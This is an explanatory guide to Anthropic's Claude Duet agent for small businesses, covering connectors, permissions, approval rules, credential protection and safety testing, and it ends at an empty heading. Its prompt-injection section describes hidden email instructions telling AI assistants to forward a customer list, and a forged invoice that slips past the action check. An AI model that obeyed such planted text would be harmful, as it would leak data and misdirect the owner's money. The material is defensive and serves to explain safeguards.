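# Claude Duet's app connections and small-business tasks

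## What Claude Duet is and who can use it

Claude Duet is an app from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In Duet, Claude works as a proactive agent for one person. It looks through that person's email, calendar, accounting software and other connected apps, messages them when something needs attention, and carries out work in those apps. Anthropic opened Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, an early version for a limited group of users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), names professionals and small business owners as the intended users.

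### Agents and chatbots

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in software, over many steps, to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only replies to messages. A chatbot can write a polite reminder about a late invoice, but somebody still has to look up which invoices are late, find the customer's address, paste in the text and press send. An agent with access to the right apps can look up those details, draft the reminder, and send it once the owner agrees. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) describes such agents as working autonomously on people's behalf, though Duet stops to ask before steps such as sending or paying.

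Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a sample conversation with the owner of a group of cafés who is opening a new one in Chicago in 26 days. Duet builds a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings. It lists 33 items as finished or on track, 7 as under watch, and one, the county health permit, as needing the owner that day. Duet has already filled in the county's form, and it asks for the $640 fee, which the owner approves in Link, a payment service. Duet then reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November and that the espresso machine's installation has been delayed until 10 November.

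A chatbot could have written the checklist if the owner had thought to ask for one and had supplied the records of the earlier openings, but filling in the form, paying the fee and requesting the inspection requires an agent. Anthropic wrote this conversation for its product page, so it illustrates what Duet is meant to do but doesn't show how often Duet can complete a real county's paperwork.

### How Duet differs from the regular Claude app

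In the regular app the user normally starts the conversation, but Duet also starts conversations itself. It sends a morning brief, a short daily message on the most important items across the connected apps. It also checks those apps every few hours during the day and, according to Anthropic, messages the user only when something needs attention.

Vonk (2026), in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, a blog post from the Netherlands, points out that "proactive" means an agent with a schedule, a memory and some judgement about what deserves a message. Because Duet checks on a schedule, it may see an urgent message too late. If a customer emails at 10:05 to cancel an 11:00 appointment, Duet may not see the email until the appointment has passed. Duet checks at intervals because continual checking would use up a subscription's limits much faster.

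Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reports that the preview version of Duet may misread an email thread or misjudge how urgent an item is. Anthropic intends to adjust Duet using what it learns from early users.

Users write or speak to Duet as they would to a colleague, in one continuing thread instead of a new chat for each question. They can also open channels, which are separate threads for separate topics that all share one memory. According to Vonk, running jobs appear in the Tasks tab and finished work, such as a slide deck or a financial model, appears in the Make tab. Only the user can mark a task as done. Duet decides how much effort a job takes and which apps it needs, and Vonk found nothing in the documentation about setting up specialist agents under Duet.

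Duet works on a remote virtual machine (a computer that exists as software on a server) with its own web browser, called the cloud browser. It keeps working while the user's phone is off, but the user cannot watch the browser or take it over. In the Chicago example, the owner would learn that the form was complete without having seen Duet fill it in, and would have to open the form to check the entries.

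### Memory, skills and apps carried over from Claude

Duet runs on the user's existing Claude account, so memory, skills and connected apps from the regular app are available from the first message. Dotson says this requires no additional setup, which is true for people who have already set up these features in Claude. A new subscriber starts with an empty memory and no connected apps.

Claude's memory is a list of separate entries, sorted by category, that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date this design to 10 July 2026; before then, Claude wrote a daily summary. Since 25 August, users have been able to view, edit or delete any entry under "Topics" in the memory settings. Claude leaves subjects such as health or beliefs out of memory unless the user turns on a setting to include them. A business owner would benefit from reading the list before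 starting with Duet, because outdated entries, such as an old price or a former employee's name, carry over to Duet too.

Skills are saved instructions for how Claude should do a particular job, such as laying out a firm's quotes. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025. The connected apps carry over through their connectors, which let Claude read from an outside app and sometimes act in it. Anthropic says more than 6,000 connectors and plugins work with Duet.

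### Whom Anthropic built it for

Larger firms have a bookkeeper to chase invoices and somebody in the office to run payroll and answer the post. In a business with no office staff, the owner does all of this, often in the evening after the paid work. A chatbot helps only with the jobs the owner remembers to bring up, so it won't catch an unpaid invoice the owner has forgotten. Shao (2026) writes in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* that an assistant that looks for such items unprompted saves users the time they spend working out what to ask, and that Duet brings this kind of administrative help within reach of an individual subscriber.

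Duet may not suit every small business. The one in Anthropic's sample conversation has several cafés, a $410,000 contract renewal and a venture capital round under way, so it is not especially small. The two early users Dotson names both work at Anthropic. Boris Cherny of Claude Code talks through to-do lists with Duet on walks, and Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule user interviews and ship code. Their work differs from that of, for example, a plumber with forty open invoices. Duet also leaves decisions to the owner, and an owner who works alone has no colleague to catch a mistake in a draft.

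The tasks below come from the launch announcement, the sample conversation, and examples that Vonk and Shao report. The last column follows Vonk's summary of the general rule that Duet reads and prepares on its own but asks before it sends, pays, signs or deletes.

| App | Task | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks or Stripe | Find unpaid invoices and draft reminders | Whether each reminder goes out |
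| Gmail and Slack | Find missed messages and draft replies | Whether to send the reply, and in what words |
| Gusto | Prepare payroll | Whether to pay it |
| Google Calendar | Schedule a meeting and prepare the invitations | Whether the invitations go out |
| Link | Request payment of a permit fee, with the form already filled in | Whether to pay |
| Several apps together | Build a dashboard or a sales forecast | Whether the figures are right |

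Vonk lists payroll in Gusto among Anthropic's examples but describes no steps, so "prepare" is an inference from the general rule. Anthropic's product page also shows the logos of DocuSign, Canva, Shopify and several other business apps. The logos indicate that Duet can work with these apps, but not which jobs it can do in them.

### Access

Duet is open only to people in the United States who subscribe to Claude Pro or Claude Max, Anthropic's paid plans for individuals, and they must join a waitlist. Once admitted, they can use it as a standalone app on iOS and Android or on the claude.ai website. Both plans include Duet during the preview, and its work counts towards the same usage limits as the rest of Claude. Anthropic has not announced a price for Duet after the preview.

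Shao reports that customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans for organisations will have to wait for Duet. This affects some of the small businesses that Duet is meant for. A five-person firm on a Team plan cannot use Duet through it, although the owner could join the waitlist with a personal Pro subscription.

Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released a month earlier, on 22 September. According to Anthropic's release notes, Opus 5.5 performs as well on most work as Claude Fable 5.1, the more powerful model launched on 1 September, and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Duet users cannot switch to another model.

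Access did not widen in the first weeks. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026), in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*, still directed readers to the waitlist. The only entry on Duet in Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November is for its launch, and the notes record no change to the eligible plans, the model or the features. They do not give the number of people admitted, so subscribers on the waitlist cannot use them to estimate how long they will wait. Shao suggests that a shortage of computing capacity could slow admissions, but notes that Anthropic has not linked the waitlist to a shortage.

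Two other Claude features from the same period are easy to confuse with Duet. Personal Finance, which Anthropic began rolling out in the United States on 5 November, lets individual subscribers link bank and credit card accounts to Claude and ask questions about their money. Claude Meetings, from 12 November, lets Team and Enterprise customers add Claude to Google Meet calls as a note-taker. Anthropic lists both as features of Claude and does not mention Duet in either entry.

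### Muse, Dots, Cowork and Claude Tag

Meta and OpenAI released similar products before Anthropic released Duet. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. About six weeks after Muse's launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) describes both products as able to reach a user's emails, logins and calendar events, so the clearest difference is the audience. Anthropic designed Duet around work and gives less priority to personal errands such as booking tickets.

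Anthropic's Cowork already does much of what Duet does, but on request. It began in January 2026 as a preview in the Claude desktop app for office work such as reports and spreadsheets, and in September Anthropic started making its abilities available in every Claude conversation. Duet sends its morning brief without being asked, while in Anthropic's tutorial *build a daily briefing across your tools*, the user asks Cowork for a briefing. Cowork then drafts a plan the user can review, reads sources such as Slack, Notion and a dashboard, and returns a prioritized list.

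Scheduling narrows that gap. Cowork users have been able to set up recurring tasks since February, and in July Anthropic began gradually rolling out a version that runs them with no device online. Vonk, who cannot get Duet in the Netherlands, plans to rebuild it from scheduled tasks and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Vonk expects the rebuilt version to fall short of Duet mainly because its main session will need a computer that stays on and its scheduled tasks will need a written rule for when a finding deserves a message.

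Claude Duet works for one person and uses that person's memory and connected apps, while Claude Tag serves a group. Since 23 June, members of organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans have been able to tag Claude in a Slack conversation and give it a task. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* explains that Claude works there under its own account, in a thread the whole team can read.

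## Connecting business apps through the Claude Marketplace

Before Claude Duet can search an inbox or find an unpaid invoice, the owner has to give it access to the app that holds the information. The owner usually does this by adding a connector from the Claude Marketplace, Anthropic's catalogue of connectors and plugins.

Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP defines a common format for apps to list the actions they offer and for AI models to request them. A software company can build one connection, called an MCP server, that any AI product supporting the standard can use, so each AI company doesn't have to write separate code for each app.

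### How a connection works

Connecting an app involves five steps, and the owner carries out the first three:

1. The owner finds the app in the catalogue and selects "Connect to Claude" or "Add". Some connectors first ask for a detail such as the region where the account is hosted.
2. Claude opens the sign-in page of the app's provider (Google's page for Gmail, for example), and the owner signs in there.
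3. The owner reviews the access that Claude is requesting and approves it.
4. The provider issues a sign-in token, a revocable digital key that lets Claude act in the account without the password.
5. The connector gives Claude a list of functions, such as searching messages or creating a draft.

*Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a separate service adds the token to each request, so Duet never handles it.

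Anthropic calls a connector's functions "tools" in Claude's settings. One connector can offer tools with very different consequences. Anthropic's listing for a connector to a board and diagram app includes tools for searching boards, updating documents, replying to comments and deleting a piece of code from a board. Claude can use only the tools the developer has provided. For example, the Marketplace describes the Slack connector as able to send messages, while its short description of the Gmail connector mentions only searching, summarizing and drafting.

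Suppose a bakery owner asks which emails from the past day are unread. Claude picks the Gmail connector's function for searching the inbox. It then writes a call consisting of the function's name and search terms, such as "is:unread newer_than:1d", Gmail's notation for unread messages less than a day old. If the owner has set the function to require approval, Claude asks before sending the call. The call goes to the connector's server with the token attached, and Gmail checks that the token permits a search of this account. Gmail returns the matching messages, and Claude reads them and writes its answer. Claude may need a second call to read a whole email thread.

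The answer depends on the search terms. If the owner opened a cancellation email on their phone that morning and forgot to reply, a search for unread mail will miss it. A better search would look for customers' messages without a reply, but this takes more tool calls because Claude has to examine the threads. In Duet, a periodic check can also prompt this kind of search without the owner asking.

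### Connectors, skills and plugins

A connector gives Claude access to an app, while a skill contains instructions for a job. With a QuickBooks connector, Claude can find overdue invoices. A skill could contain the owner's rules for reminders, such as waiting ten days after the due date and including the invoice number. Without the skill, Claude could still write a reminder, but the owner would have to explain the rules or correct the draft.

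A plugin is a set of components that are installed together. *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude* (Blanco, 2026) says that a plugin can contain connectors, skills or both. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* adds that it may also include shortcut commands and sub-agents, which are helper agents that take on part of a job. The Salesforce plugin, for example, gives Claude access to a seller's accounts and sales pipeline and comes with 37 sales skills. Anthropic released it in September 2026 as a beta for organisations that Salesforce approves.

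The difference between a connector and a plugin has since narrowed. On 24 November, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which MCP servers can supply skills as well as functions. An owner who connects an app may therefore also receive the developer's instructions for using it, which is another reason to find out who the developer is.

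### From connectors directory to Marketplace

At first, Claude supported MCP only in its desktop app, through servers that ran on the user's computer. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world* announced support for remote servers, which run on the internet. Duet needs remote servers because it works on a virtual machine, and the owner's computer may be off. Local connectors still exist as extensions for the Claude desktop app, but Duet probably can't use them, so it may not be able to connect to a bookkeeping program that keeps its files on an office computer.

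Anthropic opened its connectors directory in July 2025. The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces Comprehensive Directory for Claude Connector Tools* (2025) reported that only paying customers could connect remote apps, while everyone could use local connectors. All plans now have access to the directory.

Anthropic first used the name "Claude Marketplace" in March 2026, for a programme through which companies could buy other firms' software built on Claude. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 6 March that it was open only to Claude-powered applications. The first products included services from Snowflake, Harvey and Replit, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is launching a marketplace for AI software* (2026). In April, Claude for Operators' *The Claude Marketplace* (2026), a guide for business users, still described the Marketplace as distinct from plugins and connectors.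 The guide dates the launch to 16 March, but this must be a mistake, since Shopifreaks had written about it on 9 March.

SiliconANGLE suggested in March that Anthropic might eventually add user-created plugins. By 27 September, the Marketplace had a much wider range. *Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想* (claudenewsjp, 2026), a Japanese blog post from that date, described a catalogue of plugins, connectors, agents and consulting services. The writer thought the Marketplace could become a useful starting point for business software, but also a cluttered one, because products would be harder to tell apart as their number grew.

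Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace* page now has separate areas for adding connectors and plugins, buying agents and other products, and finding consultants. An owner who uses Duet needs only the area for connectors and plugins. Anthropic's help pages still call the catalogue of connectors the Connectors Directory. The purchasing programme continues in the area for agents and other products, where customers can count some purchases towards money they have already committed to spend with Anthropic.

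### What the figure of 6,000 includes

Anthropic says that Duet works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, a combined figure that it does not break down on Duet's product page. This does not mean that Duet can work in 6,000 different business apps. A plugin may contain a connector that also has its own entry, and one company may have several entries, as Zoho does for its email and accounting products. Other entries are too specialised for most small businesses, such as a connector for research on medicines and medical devices.

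The catalogue has grown quickly. A late-September BleepingComputer headline, linked by Claudenewsjp, gave a figure of more than 2,000 plugins and connectors. By 10 November, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) put the total at more than 9,000, including community-built entries. Anthropic has not explained the increase, but easier submission probably contributed. On 25 September, the company opened a portal where developers on paid Claude plans can submit plugins, follow the review and see how many people install them.

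### Who builds and reviews the connectors

Anthropic builds some connectors, and outside developers build the others. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit one, although on Team and Enterprise plans only an organisation's Owner can. Anthropic does not require developers to prove that they control a web domain, so a connector named after a well-known app may come from someone other than the app's maker. The business owner should check who built a connector before signing in.

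Anthropic scans each submission automatically for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". An automated process then selects some of the most useful entries for a closer review, in which reviewers test every function. Connectors that pass receive the label "Verified" and a checkmark. Developers cannot apply for the closer review.

The Verified label means that a connector met Anthropic's requirements on the day of the review. Anthropic says the review is not a security audit, and the developer can change what the connector does afterwards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* page described Verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security", but the current version refers to quality and compatibility.

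Before a user adds a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. The Community label otherwise places few limits on the connector. Given the same access to a firm's accounts, it can do as much there as a Verified connector. A high position in the catalogue or a recommendation from Claude does not indicate a closer review, because Anthropic ranks entries by usage and every entry is automatically eligible for recommendation in a chat.

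The label "Custom" marks connectors that users add themselves by entering a server's address. Anthropic does not review these. A custom connector could suit a firm with its own booking system, but a developer would have to build an MCP server for it and make the server reachable over the public internet.

### Which apps to connect first

Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* advises people to connect only services they trust and need for their work. Email and a calendar are a sensible start for most small businesses because customers' requests and appointments usually arrive there, and the owner can easily check Duet's summaries against the original messages. Accounting and payroll apps can wait until the owner has seen how well Duet handles email, because errors in them are more expensive to correct.

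Adding many connectors at once also leaves less room for other text, because their lists of functions count toward the amount of text Claude can consider in one conversation. Anthropic suggests that people with ten or more active connectors change a setting in the regular app so that Claude loads the functions only when it needs them.

A connector can appear as connected and still offer Claude no functions, so it's worth testing each one with a question whose answer the owner already knows, such as the time of tomorrow's first appointment. If a connection fails later, a "Reconnect" button appears next to the connector in Claude's settings. Until the owner signs in again, Duet can't read that app through the connector, and the owner might take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing has happened.

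### Read-only and write access

Anthropic lets users set each function, or a whole group of functions, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking every function that creates, changes or deletes something makes the connection read-only. With read-only access to QuickBooks, Duet could still list overdue invoices, but it couldn't change an invoice through the connector. A less restrictive choice is to always allow reading and require approval for changes.

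"Always allow" is riskier for functions that write data. DualEntry, which makes accounting software, warns that several functions in its connector save records as soon as Claude calls them, without a draft stage or confirmation prompt. The company recommends asking Claude to show the figures before telling it to post them. If a user sets one of these functions to "Always allow" in the regular app, Claude could enter a wrong amount in the accounts before anyone has seen it. Anthropic does not mention Duet in its instructions for these settings, and Duet also has its own approval rules. An owner who wants to approve every change should therefore choose "Needs approval" in the connector's settings as well.

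The provider may impose further limits. Since July, the Microsoft 365 connector has been able to send email and change calendar events as well as search, but only after an administrator of the firm's Microsoft accounts consents. Its access to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat app, is still read-only. If an outside IT company manages a small firm's Microsoft accounts, the firm may have to ask that company to consent.

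### A personal or a shared account

Claude has the same permissions in an app as the account the owner signs in with. If an employee's login can't open the payroll records, a connector that uses that login can't either. A connector that uses an owner's login usually has access to everything.

For this reason, it may be better to create a separate login with fewer rights. Some accounting apps, for example, let the owner add a user who can see invoices but not salaries. With a separate login, the app's history would also show which changes came through the connector. These would otherwise appear under the owner's name. The main drawback is cost, since many apps charge for each user.

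For email, the owner's own account is usually the practical choice, because Duet is supposed to watch the owner's messages. Connecting a shared address, such as a general inquiries inbox, gives one person's Duet access to everything colleagues send and receive there. Employees and customers may not expect this, and the owner should tell employees beforehand.

Some custom connectors use one shared credential for all their users. Claude can then access whatever that credential can, even records the person asking couldn't open in the app. A firm that builds such a connector should give the credential only the permissions that every user is allowed to have.

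### What disconnecting removes

Users can end or limit a connection in several ways. The effects in this table come from Anthropic's connector instructions and Pogorelec's report on Duet.

| Owner's action | What it stops or deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the connector off in a chat | Claude's use of the app in that chat | The connection, which Claude can use in other chats |
| Block a function | Claude's use of that function | The connection and its other functions |
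| Disconnect the app | New access to the app, in both Claude and Duet | Information already in Duet's memory |
| Delete the history and reset the memory | The information that Duet carries from one task to the next | The connection, unless the owner has also ended it |
| Delete the Claude account | All information that Duet has stored | The records in the apps themselves |

There is also a "Remove" option, which takes the connector off the user's list as well as ending the connection.

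Because the memory remains, Duet may keep using old information from an app it can no longer read. Suppose Duet has noted that a customer owes $2,300, and the owner then disconnects QuickBooks. If the customer pays the next day, Duet cannot see the payment and may still bring up the debt. The owner can prevent this by deleting the entry from Claude's memory when disconnecting the app. If the amount also appears in an earlier conversation, the owner would have to delete that conversation too.

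Disconnecting an app does not delete data that the connector's developer may have kept. Connected services process data on their own computers and under their own terms, which Anthropic does not control, so an owner who wants this data deleted has to ask the developer.

An owner can also end up with two connections to the same app when the provider moves its connector to a new server address. The existing connection still works, but Claude lists it as a custom connector and shows the catalogue entry as not installed. If the owner adds the connector again without removing the old one, both are active. Disconnecting one leaves the other with access, so the owner should check the whole list, including the custom connectors.

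### Apps without a connector

Duet can use its cloud browser for websites that have no connector, such as those of a county permit office or a small supplier. The owner enters the password in a form in the Claude app, which passes it to the browser without showing it to Duet. Duet can then open pages, fill in fields and click buttons.

Claude is usually faster and makes fewer mistakes with a connector than on a website. To find an unpaid invoice through a connector, Claude sends one request and receives the customer, amount and due date as labelled data. On a website, it may have to sign in, close a pop-up, open the right menu, set a filter and read several pages of results. It can misread a page or click the wrong button at any of these steps, and a new page layout can make a familiar task harder.

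Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task on a website takes 20 steps and Claude gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly about 82% of the time. If the task takes two connector calls at the same rate, it will succeed about 98% of the time. These rates are illustrative and do not come from tests of Duet. Connector calls can also go wrong, for instance when two customers have similar names and Claude selects the wrong one.

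go9x's *What Are Claude Connectors?*, a beginner's guide, calls clicking through a web page the least dependable way to reach an app and recommends it only when there is no alternative. Browser work also uses up a subscription's limits faster than ordinary chat, according to Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension. Duet's cloud browser probably has the same disadvantage, because Claude has to read and respond to each page there too.

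Before relying on the browser, an owner can check whether Zapier, a service that automates work between apps, supports the app they need. DirJournal reports that Zapier's connector reaches more than 8,000 apps and can be used for apps that have no connector of their own. The owner must also give Zapier access to the app, so one more company handles the firm's data.

### Interactive connectors

An interactive connector shows part of an app inside Claude, where the user can see and edit its content. For instance, when someone asks about a project, Claude can open the Asana task board in the conversation instead of describing it. Anthropic introduced the first interactive connectors in January 2026 and brought them to its mobile app in March.

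On 10 November, Anthropic extended Claude's app connections so that partners can embed much more of their apps. *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Asana, Canva, Dropbox, monday.com and Smartsheet among the first partners and reports that Shopify is working on its own version. An app can open beside the conversation or fill the screen, and the user can watch Claude make changes. The larger views are available on the web and in the desktop app on all plans, including the free one, but not yet on phones.

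Interactive connectors use the permissions the user granted when connecting the app. Changes need the same approval as other connector actions, and a user who has chosen "Always allow" is not asked to approve them. Cornelißen recommends setting write access as strictly as for a new colleague on probation. He found no information from Anthropic on how much of a conversation an embedded app can see or how long it keeps the data it displays. Users cannot make purchases in the views that open within a conversation.

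Nothing so far suggests that the interactive views work in Duet. Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* lists them as available in Claude, Cowork, the desktop app and the mobile apps, but does not mention Duet. Duet can still use the connectors' ordinary functions, since connected apps carry over from Claude. An owner who wants to see a Canva design that Duet has changed could open it in Canva or in the regular Claude app on a computer.

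## What Duet does alone, what needs approval and what it refuses

A connector's settings determine what Duet can do in an app, but Duet must also follow Anthropic's rules about when to ask first. If an owner gives Duet full access to an email account, for example, Duet still has to ask before it deletes a message. It refuses a few actions even if the owner approves them.

| Rule | Actions | Example |
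|---|---|---|
| Duet acts without asking | Reading connected apps, drafting messages, building documents and dashboards | Drafting a reminder about a late invoice |
| Duet asks first | Sending potentially sensitive messages, paying, signing, deleting, creating accounts | Opening an account with a new supplier |
| Duet refuses, even with approval | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, entering someone else's account | Moving money from the firm's savings to its checking account |

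The rules on approval and refusal come from Anthropic's page *Claude Duet Safety, Privacy, and Security*. A contributor to the Taiwanese technology site iThome has summarized the page, and Pogorelec reported on it.

Duet can read and draft without approval because the owner can discard the result. Mistakes in this work can still do harm, and the owner gets no approval request that might reveal them. If Duet leaves a customer's complaint out of a summary, the owner may never hear of it.

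Payments and new accounts need approval every time. Duet has no "don't ask again" setting, so an owner cannot approve a supplier's monthly bill once and let Duet pay it for the rest of the year. The same rules apply when Duet works in the background, so if it prepares a payment at 5 a.m., it has to wait for the owner's answer.

The refusals will affect some businesses more than others. A shop owner can easily move money between the firm's accounts in the bank's app, but a bookkeeper or web designer who works in clients' accounts all day may get much less use out of Duet if it treats a client's login as someone else's account. Neither Pogorelec nor the iThome summary discusses logins that a client has shared willingly.

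The examples of actions that need approval don't include changes to existing records, such as a new price in an online shop or a corrected address in QuickBooks. Duet may therefore make some of these changes without asking, unless the connector's "Needs approval" setting prevents it. An owner can find out by trying a harmless change.

### Which messages need approval

Reports differ on whether Duet asks before it sends any message or only certain ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) lists "sending a message" among the actions that need approval, without limiting it to particular messages. Vonk also gives a general rule that Duet asks before it sends. Anthropic's safety page has a narrower rule, reported by both Pogorelec and the iThome summary, that Duet asks before sending messages that may be sensitive. Since the safety page is where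 Anthropic sets out Duet's safeguards in detail, owners should rely on the narrower rule and expect some routine messages to go out without a request for approval.

The sample conversation on Anthropic's product page fits this reading. After the café owner pays the permit fee, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection date, and the conversation shows no approval for that request. Later the owner tells Duet to send a pitch deck to an investor, but Duet still shows the draft and asks "Send from you?" The conversation may leave out steps, so it is only weak evidence of how Duet behaves.

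Neither account of the safety page defines "potentially sensitive", so a price quote or an apology to an unhappy customer might or might not count. An owner who wants to see every message before it goes out can tell Duet so and set the connector's sending functions to "Needs approval". It's also worth checking the email account's Sent folder during the first weeks for any message Duet sent without asking for approval.

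### How Duet checks an outgoing email

Suppose a landscaper asks Duet to confirm a Thursday start with a customer, Dana, and to tell her how to pay the deposit. Duet reads the email thread and drafts a reply. It also finds the firm's bank account number in an old message and copies it into the draft. The email then goes through these steps:

1. **Action check.** A separate automated classifier compares the proposed action with what the landscaper asked for. An email to Dana about the start date and the deposit matches the request. An email to an unknown address would not.
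2. **Sensitive-information check.** Another classifier looks for private data in the message. It finds the bank account number and blocks the email.
3. **Revision.** Duet removes the number and submits a new version, which might direct Dana to the payment link on her invoice instead.
4. **Approval card.** The landscaper sees the revised email and approves or declines it.
5. **Sending.** If the landscaper approves, Duet sends the email through the connected account.

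Pogorelec does not specify which of the two checks runs first. But a blocked message needs approval after Duet revises it, so the owner should see the version that will go out.

The approval card shows the action, its destination and its content, including every recipient. In Anthropic's sample conversation, the card for the investor's email shows the recipient's name and company, the subject line and the text. The card for the permit fee shows the amount, the purpose and the payment service. It has a button to approve the payment in Link, a "Not now" button and an eight-minute time limit. An owner who is driving or serving a customer could easily miss it, which would delay the permit.

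The action check can stop an email to someone the owner didn't mean to contact, while the sensitive-information check can catch private data that shouldn't leave the firm, such as a Social Security number, even in an email to the right person. The approval card gives the owner a chance to catch errors that both classifiers miss.

### The two tiers of private information

Anthropic divides private information into two tiers. Duet must never share passwords or other credentials, full payment card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the owner asks it to. It may share information in the other tier, which includes health and financial details, only with the owner's explicit consent.

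An instruction to send the information can count as consent. If an owner writes "Tell the insurer that Sam hurt his back on Monday", Duet does not need separate permission to mention the injury. The email may still need approval, because consent to mention the injury does not cover the wording or the recipients.

The stricter tier rules out some ordinary office work. Many firms give customers a bank account number for payments, and Pogorelec mentions no exception for a firm's own number. The check also covers files that Duet uploads through its browser. A self-employed person may have to give a client a W-9, the US form that supplies a taxpayer's identification number. If the form contains a Social Security number, they will probably have to send it without Duet's help.

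According to its launch announcement, Anthropic enforces the tiers with a safety system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and a new classifier. The prompt should keep Claude from putting private data into a message, and the classifier should catch the data if Claude includes it anyway. Anthropic says that during the preview these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. For instance, a long order number might look like a card number.

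### How passwords and sign-in tokens stay out of reach

Anthropic keeps passwords and sign-in tokens away from Claude so that no one can trick it into revealing them.

According to iThome's summary of Anthropic's safety page, the form where the owner enters a website's password encrypts it with a single-use key that exists only on the machine running the cloud browser. For connected apps, Claude uses a placeholder instead of the sign-in token.

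Claude can control the cloud browser only through a fixed set of commands. It receives the page's text and any downloaded files, but not the website's code or its cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user signed in. Withholding cookies matters because someone who steals one can sometimes get into an account without the password.

Criminals could still imitate the password form. The real form appears only in Claude's app or website, during a sign-in the owner has started. An owner who is emailed a link to "reconnect Duet" should not enter a password on the page it opens.

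Websites can also block Duet, because its browser identifies itself as an agent and uses internet addresses that Anthropic has published. Before the launch, Anthropic contacted some large websites and let them choose whether to refuse Duet's requests. If Duet cannot get into a supplier's website, the supplier may be blocking agents even though the password is correct.

Support for 1Password, a password manager, would save owners from typing passwords into the form. *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Claude can already use a person's logins through 1Password without the credentials reaching the model. PCWPlus' *Már rábízhatod a Calude-ra a jelszavaidat, ha mered*, a Hungarian article from the same month, describes the steps. When Claude needs a login, 1Password asks the user for biometric approval, such as a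 fingerprint. It then enters the password and any one-time code directly on the website. The approval covers only one session and the logins selected for that task.

On 26 October, Pogorelec described 1Password support for Duet as planned, although Duet's product page already showed 1Password's logo. If 1Password works with Duet as it does with Claude, Duet will need the owner's fingerprint for each new session and won't be able to sign in while the owner is asleep.

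Vargas (2026) points out in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* that this protection ends once Claude has logged in. Claude can then do whatever the website allows the account holder to do, so the owner's safety depends on the approval rules and the two checks.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page to make an AI agent act against its user. It can work because an AI model receives both the owner's request and the email as text, and may mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction from the owner. Anyone who knows a firm's email address can send text that Duet will read.

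An email that looks like a supplier's price list might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to forward the firm's customer list to an outside address. If Claude followed the instruction, it would prepare the outgoing email and might describe it as routine. Asking Claude to check its own work would be unreliable, because the hidden text could also influence the check.

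Anthropic therefore runs the action check outside the model that does the task. The owner never asked Duet to send the customer list anywhere, so the classifier should stop the email. The approval card is also outside the model, so Claude can propose an action, but neither Claude nor anything in an email or on a web page can answer the card.

These safeguards are weaker when the attacker wants something that resembles the owner's request. Suppose the owner asks Duet to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the latest invoice in the inbox is a forgery. The payment matches the request, so the action check may let it through. The owner would have to notice on the card that the money is going to the wrong company.

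EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns its safeguards are not perfect. Anthropic advises Claude in Chrome users to start with websites they trust and to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown users. The advice also makes sense for Duet, because an owner cannot watch the cloud browser and step in when a page looks suspicious.

### How Anthropic tested the safeguards

Before the launch, red teams acted as attackers to look for weaknesses in Duet. An outside security firm with access to the source code also tried to break into it. Anthropic's public bug bounty programme covers Duet, so outside researchers can report flaws.

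According to the iThome summary, Anthropic also ran Duet through three versions of its test tasks: one normal, one with injected instructions, and one that tried to lead Duet into exceeding its authority. Follow-up tests of the cloud browser and the password form were still under way on 26 October. The summary gives no results, so it does not show how often an attack on Duet succeeds.

The closest figures for Duet's action check come from Claude Code, which uses the same classifier. Anthropic calls it the auto mode classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reported that the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did when they reviewed them themselves.

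华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the experiment. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

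The experiment is relevant to prompt injection because it indicates how often the classifier stops a plainly harmful action that nobody asked for. It does not indicate how often hidden instructions would mislead Claude, because the dangerous command was already in the request and Claude had not read any hidden instructions. The classifier could stop a smaller share of harmful actions in Duet, because a harmful email often looks more ordinary than a command that deletes a database.

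### Approval fatigue

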